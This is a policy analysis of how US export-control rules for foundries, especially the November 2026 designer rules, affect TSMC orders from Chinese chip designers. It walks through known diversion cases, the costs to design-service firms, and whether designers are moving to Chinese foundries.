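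One possible reason for the holds on non-Chinese orders is that TSMC has to check each designer's location and ultimate parent again. Another is that some non-Chinese designers now need a status they don't have. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the rule would delay shipments to many chip developers worldwide and hit start-ups in many Asian countries. But Tom's Hardware overstates the rule when it writes that designers using 16 nanometres or below must obtain documents from an approved designer. A Taiwanese or Japanese designer can still clear a small chip through the packaging routes, because BIS withdrew those routes only for certain countries.

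Reuters also reported, citing a separate source with direct knowledge, that some Chinese AI designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until 19 November. This is surprising because the US Commerce Department had ordered TSMC two years earlier to stop shipping AI-capable chips at that level to China. The designers may have kept their chips small enough for the packaging routes, or TSMC may have judged that the chips fell outside the order. Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements.

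### Why would TSMC restrict 28-nanometre chips?

The presumption about data-centre chips doesn't normally apply at 28 nanometres, so the ban on HBM and advanced packaging appears to go beyond what it requires. Reuters's sources gave no reason for the ban.

TSMC likely refuses HBM and advanced packaging even on old processes partly because an old-process chip can help to deliver newer components. In the shipments that analysts attributed to Faraday, a cheap 16-nanometre die allegedly served as cover for HBM, and a 28-nanometre die could do the same. With advanced packaging, a client could join a harmless TSMC die to a powerful one from another foundry. Refusing both features also means TSMC doesn't have to judge what the client will do with the package.

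These conditions leave AI chip designers with a poor substitute. A 28-nanometre process fits very roughly a third as many transistors into a given area as a 7-nanometre one. A 7-nanometre accelerator with a TPP of 3,200 would reach only about 1,000 in the same area at 28 nanometres, even at the same clock speed. Without advanced packaging, the designer can't make up the difference by placing several dies close together, and without HBM the processor will often wait for data. The chip could still run a camera or a small AI model in a household device, but it would be a weak choice for training large models.

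### Alchip, GUC and their Chinese clients

Reuters's report names no design-service firm and includes no comment from Alchip, GUC or any Chinese chip designer. It isn't clear how many Chinese projects Alchip or GUC has had to stop. Judging by their existing business, Alchip seems to have more to lose.

Alchip's main known Chinese project is a driver-assistance chip, almost certainly Li Auto's M100, whose advertised performance is well above the 3A090.a threshold. BIS may have licensed it earlier, and the new rule doesn't by itself cancel an existing licence. If TSMC had been clearing it another way, future orders now need a licence. The next-generation chip reportedly in development also needs a licence.

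GUC seems less exposed, because its main Chinese clients reportedly make consumer products on mature processes. These orders can continue under TSMC's reported guidance if they use 28 or 40 nanometre processes and don't need advanced packaging. The halt would apply to a client that has since moved to 16 or 12 nanometres, even for a non-AI chip.

Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments that were already en route. This probably doesn't help a client whose wafers are still in the factory. A design-service firm that has bought the wafers may be left with goods it can't deliver and a dispute over who pays.

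### The routes that remain

| Route | Legal position | How open in practice |
|---|---|---|
| US licence for a chip at 16 nanometres or below | Available on application | Likely for phone chips, according to one insider; doubtful for AI accelerators |
| Older process at TSMC | No new licence requirement for most simple chips | Open at 28 and 40 nanometres, without HBM or advanced packaging |
| Approval by BIS as a chip designer | Not available to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Closed |
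| Foundry in China | Outside the licence requirements on TSMC's shipments | Open, but capacity is short |

The chance of getting a licence depends heavily on what the chip can do. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. The conditions suit an American company selling an existing product. According to the summary in Federal Register (2026), the chip must already have been on sale in the United States, and an independent laboratory there must test its performance. The exporter must also certify that making chips for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or better products for American users.

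An accelerator that a Chinese company designed for its own data centres and did not sell in the United States would fail the first of those conditions, and BIS would probably start from a presumption of denial. A Chinese phone processor may not be on sale in the United States either, so the insider's optimism is based on an expectation that BIS will consider the chip's real performance and not just the January conditions. It is unclear how BIS will apply those conditions to foundry orders under the November rule.

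Most Chinese designers can use only TSMC's older processes without first asking Washington for permission. A suspended rule could restrict even these orders if Entity List parties own at least half of the designer. The rule was due to return on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it would cover any chip subject to the EAR, whatever the process.

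BIS can't approve a Chinese designer under the present criteria, and opening an office abroad doesn't change that if the designer's ultimate parent is in China. A founder could set up a separate company in Singapore with no Chinese parent. That company could apply for approved status, but it would have to disclose its owners and affiliates to BIS and would have no packaging route while it waited.

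A designer that moves to a foundry in China avoids the American licence on the finished chip, but it would have to pay for most of the physical design again and wait for manufacturing capacity. Asianet Newsable mentions capacity constraints at Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, and rising memory prices. Huawei already uses SMIC for its own accelerators, so a smaller designer that loses its place at TSMC has to compete with Huawei for the same advanced wafers.

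## Would the present rules have stopped the known cases, and what do they cost?

The rules in force since 19 November 2026 would require a US licence for Phytium's 16-nanometre server processors, the dies that Sophgo ordered and Li Auto's driving chip. All three designers were openly Chinese, and TSMC can no longer clear an advanced chip from a Chinese designer on its own authority. A designer that hides its Chinese owner could still avoid the licence requirement. Much of the burden falls on makers of phone, television and car chips, and on small designers that BIS hasn't approved.

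### Four orders under today's rules

The table uses each company's status when it placed its order, so it leaves out later additions to the Entity List. The fourth row is hypothetical.

| Order | Did TSMC know the designer was Chinese? | Does the presumption of 3A090.a apply? | Who could rebut it now? | Is a licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phytium server processor, 16 nm | Very probably | Yes | Nobody, unless Alchip counts as the designer | Yes |
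| Sophgo die, 7 nm | Yes, but not that the dies would reach Huawei | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Li Auto driving chip, 5 nm | Apparently | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Accelerator from a Taiwanese company with a hidden Chinese owner, 7 nm | No | Yes | The company itself, while it passes as authorized | Yes, but TSMC wouldn't know |

The present rules catch Phytium's chips only because of who designed them. A server processor does little of the arithmetic that TPP measures. A 64-core chip that performs 0.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second has a TPP of 0.6 × 64, or about 38, which is less than a hundredth of the 4,800 threshold.

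The January 2025 rule would probably have let it through as well. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the largest die a foundry can print is about 850 square millimetres. A single-die chip on that process therefore has at most about 25 billion transistors, which is under the 30 billion limit, and TSMC could have attested to the count. The November rule closed this route to Chinese designers.

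In 2021 the main safeguard was Phytium's own pledge. Under a licence requirement, BIS might still have approved an ordinary server chip, but the application would have given US officials a reason to look at Phytium's state owners and its customers before production.

Phytium's chips would now need a licence even if they used an older process or had a Taiwanese designer of record, because in October 2022 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to certain companies already on the Entity List, including Phytium. Without that change, two gaps would remain. The presumption doesn't normally cover 28-nanometre chips, and the 1500 series, one of the two that Chinese military researchers named in their papers, is generally described as a 28-nanometre product. The rules also don't define "designer". If TSMC could treat Alchip as the designer because Alchip did the layout, Alchip could truthfully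 state a TPP of 38 and the chips could go to China.

Sophgo is the best case for the designer rules. The die in Huawei's accelerator had about 60 billion transistors, assuming a typical 7-nanometre density of roughly 90 million per square millimetre. That was enough to raise the October 2023 red flag once HBM was added, but the memory was added during packaging, so a foundry that saw only the die could have missed the warning. The presumption in the designer rules depends on the process and the designer, and TSMC knew both when Sophgo placed the order. TSMC would have needed a licence even if it had believed everything Sophgo told it, and nobody would have had to discover Huawei's part.

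The same is true of PowerAIR, the Singapore customer that TSMC reportedly dropped. Unless BIS had approved PowerAIR, TSMC would now need a licence to make any 3A090.a chip PowerAIR designed, and any other logic chip at 16 nanometres or below that nobody could show to be outside 3A090.a.

The designer rules change less for Li Auto's chip. Its advertised performance is about twice the threshold, so an accurate datasheet would lead to the same licence requirement with or without them. The reported refusal at the end of 2024 also came before BIS created approved and authorized designers. The new rule matters more for a weaker successor. Until 18 November, a car chip with a TPP under 4,800 and fewer than 30 billion transistors could reach China without a licence. It now needs one, so a Chinese carmaker that cuts a chip's performance to comply gets, at most, a better chance of approval.

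In the hypothetical case, a company in Hsinchu designs an accelerator with a TPP of 6,000, and a Taiwanese nominee holds its shares for a company in Shenzhen. The Hsinchu company meets the visible tests for an authorized designer and agrees to supply data for TSMC's reports to BIS. The November licence requirement covers 3A090.a chips only if their designer is neither approved nor authorized, and delivery within Taiwan needs no licence based on destination. TSMC could therefore ship the chips with a truthful datasheet and report the quantity to BIS.

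The shipment would still be illegal without a licence, because the chips are for a company whose ultimate parent is in China. But neither TSMC nor BIS would have a reason to act until somebody identified that parent. The rules therefore make it much less useful to falsify performance figures and much more useful to falsify a shareholder register.

### Why control the designer as well as the chip?

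BIS had seen Chinese companies use "intermediaries and/or shell companies" to get around the controls, and concluded that limits on chip performance weren't enough. The case for controlling the designer depends on three premises: customers can lie about what a chip does, the relevant designers are few enough to vet, and someone can check who owns them.

A foundry often can't tell whether a chip's claimed performance is false, because its contract may forbid it from analysing the design and a packager can combine dies later. BIS therefore preferred facts that a foundry can verify, such as the process and the transistor count.

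BIS could have dealt with the contracts directly, by requiring customers to let foundries analyse their designs. Lennart Heim of RAND judged from the design of the Sophgo die that TSMC shouldn't have made it for a Chinese company, so a competent reader of the layout could probably have caught it. But analysis wouldn't show what a packager does with the die afterwards, and it would be expensive for the foundry to do on every order.

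Another objection is that a small chip has little performance to hide. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they were unlikely to be used to train AI. This is a good objection for an ordinary phone processor, but an AI chip of about that size could still fall under 3A090.a. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or nearly 200 per billion transistors. An equally efficient chip with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of nearly 2,000, which is above 1,600, and on a recent process it would be dense enough to be covered. The association seems to have anticipated some of this, because it offered a narrower exemption that left out chips with HBM or with fast links between dies.

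A few chip designers account for most of the revenue, but there are many small ones. The original approved list had only 33 names, while TSMC had 534 customers in 2025, some of them design-service firms with many clients of their own. Apple and Nvidia are the easiest to vet because their identity is not in doubt. The hardest are 15-person start-ups, the kind of company a front would imitate.

Ownership can be checked because it leaves traces in registers, bank records and contracts over years, whereas a false TPP is one number on a datasheet. An approved designer also has to report material changes to BIS promptly, and BIS can suspend or revoke its listing. Nominee ownership is the most obvious problem, because the register then names the wrong person and every other document matches it.

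Restructured companies are harder to classify even when nobody lies. Suppose a Chinese chip company sells its design team to a new company in Tokyo, and five unrelated Chinese investors buy 15% each. The new company is 75% Chinese-owned, but no single investor controls it, so it arguably has no Chinese ultimate parent and could be authorized. Under the summary of the November rule, foundries must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China, which would turn up all five investors, but the test for authorized designers still depends on the ultimate parent. Conversely, a founder who has bought out his Chinese shareholders may wait months while a cautious foundry confirms that they have gone.

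BIS seems right to worry that companies based in China could be pressured to mislead foundries, but a Taiwanese or Japanese designer can also lie for money, and Huawei could have offered a lot of it.

Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, although the H200's TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold. It is odd that a Chinese buyer may be able to get a licensed H200 while a Chinese designer waits for a licence for a phone processor. Supporters could reply that BIS knows exactly what an H200 is and can count how many go to China, whereas it has to take a Chinese design largely on trust. That explains why BIS wants to see the phone chip, but not why the designer should still have to wait once BIS has seen it.

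The argument for controlling the designer is strong for large dies, because under the present rules the facts TSMC already had would have been enough to block the Sophgo order. For small chips, the strength of the argument depends on how quickly BIS grants licences.

### What the rules cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association made the most detailed public complaint about the January 2025 rule. Its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, so its complaint is good evidence of how the rule affects large companies but weaker evidence for start-ups. The association also has an interest in fewer controls.

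The association's strongest example is multi-project wafers, the shared prototype wafers on which the foundry has to clear every design separately. It asked BIS to exempt these wafers entirely or, failing that, to exempt up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user per run. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Sophgo orders produced 2.9 million dies for Huawei, which would have taken more than 4,800 batches of 600. An exemption of that size would therefore carry little risk if the foundry counted repeat orders. BIS doesn't appear to have adopted it.

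The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have underestimated the paperwork. When it moved the application deadline in April 2026, it expected 75 more requests to take 38 hours in total, or about half an hour each. A large company has staff who prepare such requests, but a start-up would probably pay a law firm, and the first call alone might take longer than half an hour. BIS also expected 20 new approved designers. If they all come from those 75 requests, about a quarter of the applicants will succeed.

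Chip designers in some friendly countries have no easy option. Israeli companies can't be authorized. Israel is also in Country Group D:4, the missile-technology list, so its designers have lost the packaging routes for small chips too, unless the regulation makes an exception that the law firms' summaries don't mention. Approval may not suit them, because BIS described the application in January 2025 as one for designers planning at least one 3A090.a chip, and a company that makes only car sensors has no such plan. However, the regulation requires only that applicants have designed chips or have credible plans to.

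Held shipments are the most visible cost, but nobody has measured them. The Vanguard USA noted that the reports don't give the number of shipments or the length of the delay, and Asianet Newsable, relaying the Financial Times, adds that customers don't know when deliveries will resume. According to Tom's Hardware, 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old and are used in phones, televisions and cars. A few weeks' delay would be a nuisance for a television maker, but a phone maker could miss a product launch.

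A three-month halt would delay or destroy at most about US$62 million of Alchip's revenue. That is what the firm earned from Asia outside Japan in the first quarter of 2026, and the estimate assumes that all of it came from Chinese clients on advanced processes. GUC earned roughly US$65 million a quarter in China in 2024, but its main Chinese clients reportedly use mature processes that TSMC still offers. The harm to Alchip could be greater than the lost revenue alone, because it has already done the engineering for a Chinese chip and earns much of its return from selling the chip in volume. Its American orders are far larger, though.

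TSMC has more Chinese revenue at stake in dollars. Chinese customers brought in 11% of its 2024 revenue, or about US$9.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't revokes TSMC's authorization to ship tools to its fabs* (2025). The share fell to 8.6% in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish how much of its Chinese revenue comes from chips at 16 nanometres and below. AI chip orders are so strong that it could probably sell much of that capacity to other customers.

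### How BIS and supporters of the controls reply

BIS's main reply is that most designers don't need a licence. In the January 2025 rule, BIS argued that having a few foundries file the reports kept the burden "minimal", and it extended the April deadline for designers who weren't ready. The November rule already applies, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still soften it.

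Supporters of the foundry rule in Congress argue that without it there would be another case like Sophgo's. In a letter to BIS that the House Select Committee on China (2026) sent on 6 August, John Moolenaar called the rule "indispensable" to keeping the US lead in AI. He wrote that before the rule, Chinese companies and their fronts could simply lie to TSMC about a chip's specifications and end user.

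The January 2025 presumption relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS wasn't enforcing. Moolenaar worried that a foundry could therefore conclude it was free to send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the new checks. He suggested that BIS either publish guidance or add a separate worldwide requirement to section 744.23. BIS added the requirement in November.

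His letter also weakens one complaint about the costs. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the January 2025 rule throughout, and they had a record year. Their results don't show what the November rule will cost, because it removed the routes that had made compliance cheap. Morrison Foerster says some of its changes were unexpected and will have "major implications for a broad set of industries".

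The letter asked BIS to brief the committee by 31 August on any diversion it had found that resulted from foundries not following the rule. No answer appears to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the rule has caught anybody or has mainly deterred front companies.

### Have Chinese designers moved to Chinese firms?

VeriSilicon and Brite Semiconductor, both in Shanghai, do the same kind of work as Alchip and GUC. VeriSilicon designs chips for clients and licenses circuit blocks. SMIC, China's leading foundry, is a shareholder in Brite. If American rules were driving designers out of Taiwan, VeriSilicon and Brite should be among the companies that benefit.

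There appears to be no public evidence that named clients left Alchip or GUC for either firm because of the rules. Both are listed and publish accounts, but rising orders wouldn't show that clients had switched, since China has many new AI chip projects that never had a Taiwanese supplier. A prospectus that named a designer's old and new service firms would be much better evidence.

The known foundry choices suggest that Chinese chip designers preferred foreign foundries while they could get them, and have been slow to leave. Li Auto apparently stayed with Alchip after its first design was refused. Reuters' source said that some Chinese AI designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the November rule took effect. Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance went to Samsung when Nvidia processors were in short supply, according to the Financial Times report relayed by Asianet Newsable.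 Huawei is the major exception, because it had no choice.

Changing only the design-service firm wouldn't help with an order at TSMC, because a Chinese service firm can't be authorized and the client's nationality matters as much as before. Using TSMC's factory in Nanjing, which makes car and consumer chips on 16-, 12- and 28-nanometre processes, wouldn't help either, because the presumption also applies to transfers within a country and TSMC is the foundry there too. Tom's Hardware expected American limits on equipment for that factory to benefit SMIC and Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry.

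A real move therefore requires a new layout at SMIC, which is short of capacity. For AI accelerators, this shortage helps Washington, at least for a few years. If SMIC's advanced lines are full, an accelerator designer that moves there from TSMC takes capacity from Huawei or another customer, and China's total supply of AI chips falls by roughly the amount TSMC used to make. The Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that customers will "design out" American technology concerns a longer period, in which SMIC uses the extra orders to pay for new lines and improve its yields.

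Chinese designers of phone and car chips may use SMIC's 14-nanometre process, if it meets their needs, rather than wait for an American licence. The United States gains little from that, because these chips weren't the reason for the controls. BIS would also lose information, because it learns from licence applications what a Chinese designer is making and who will buy it, and it gets no such record of orders at SMIC.
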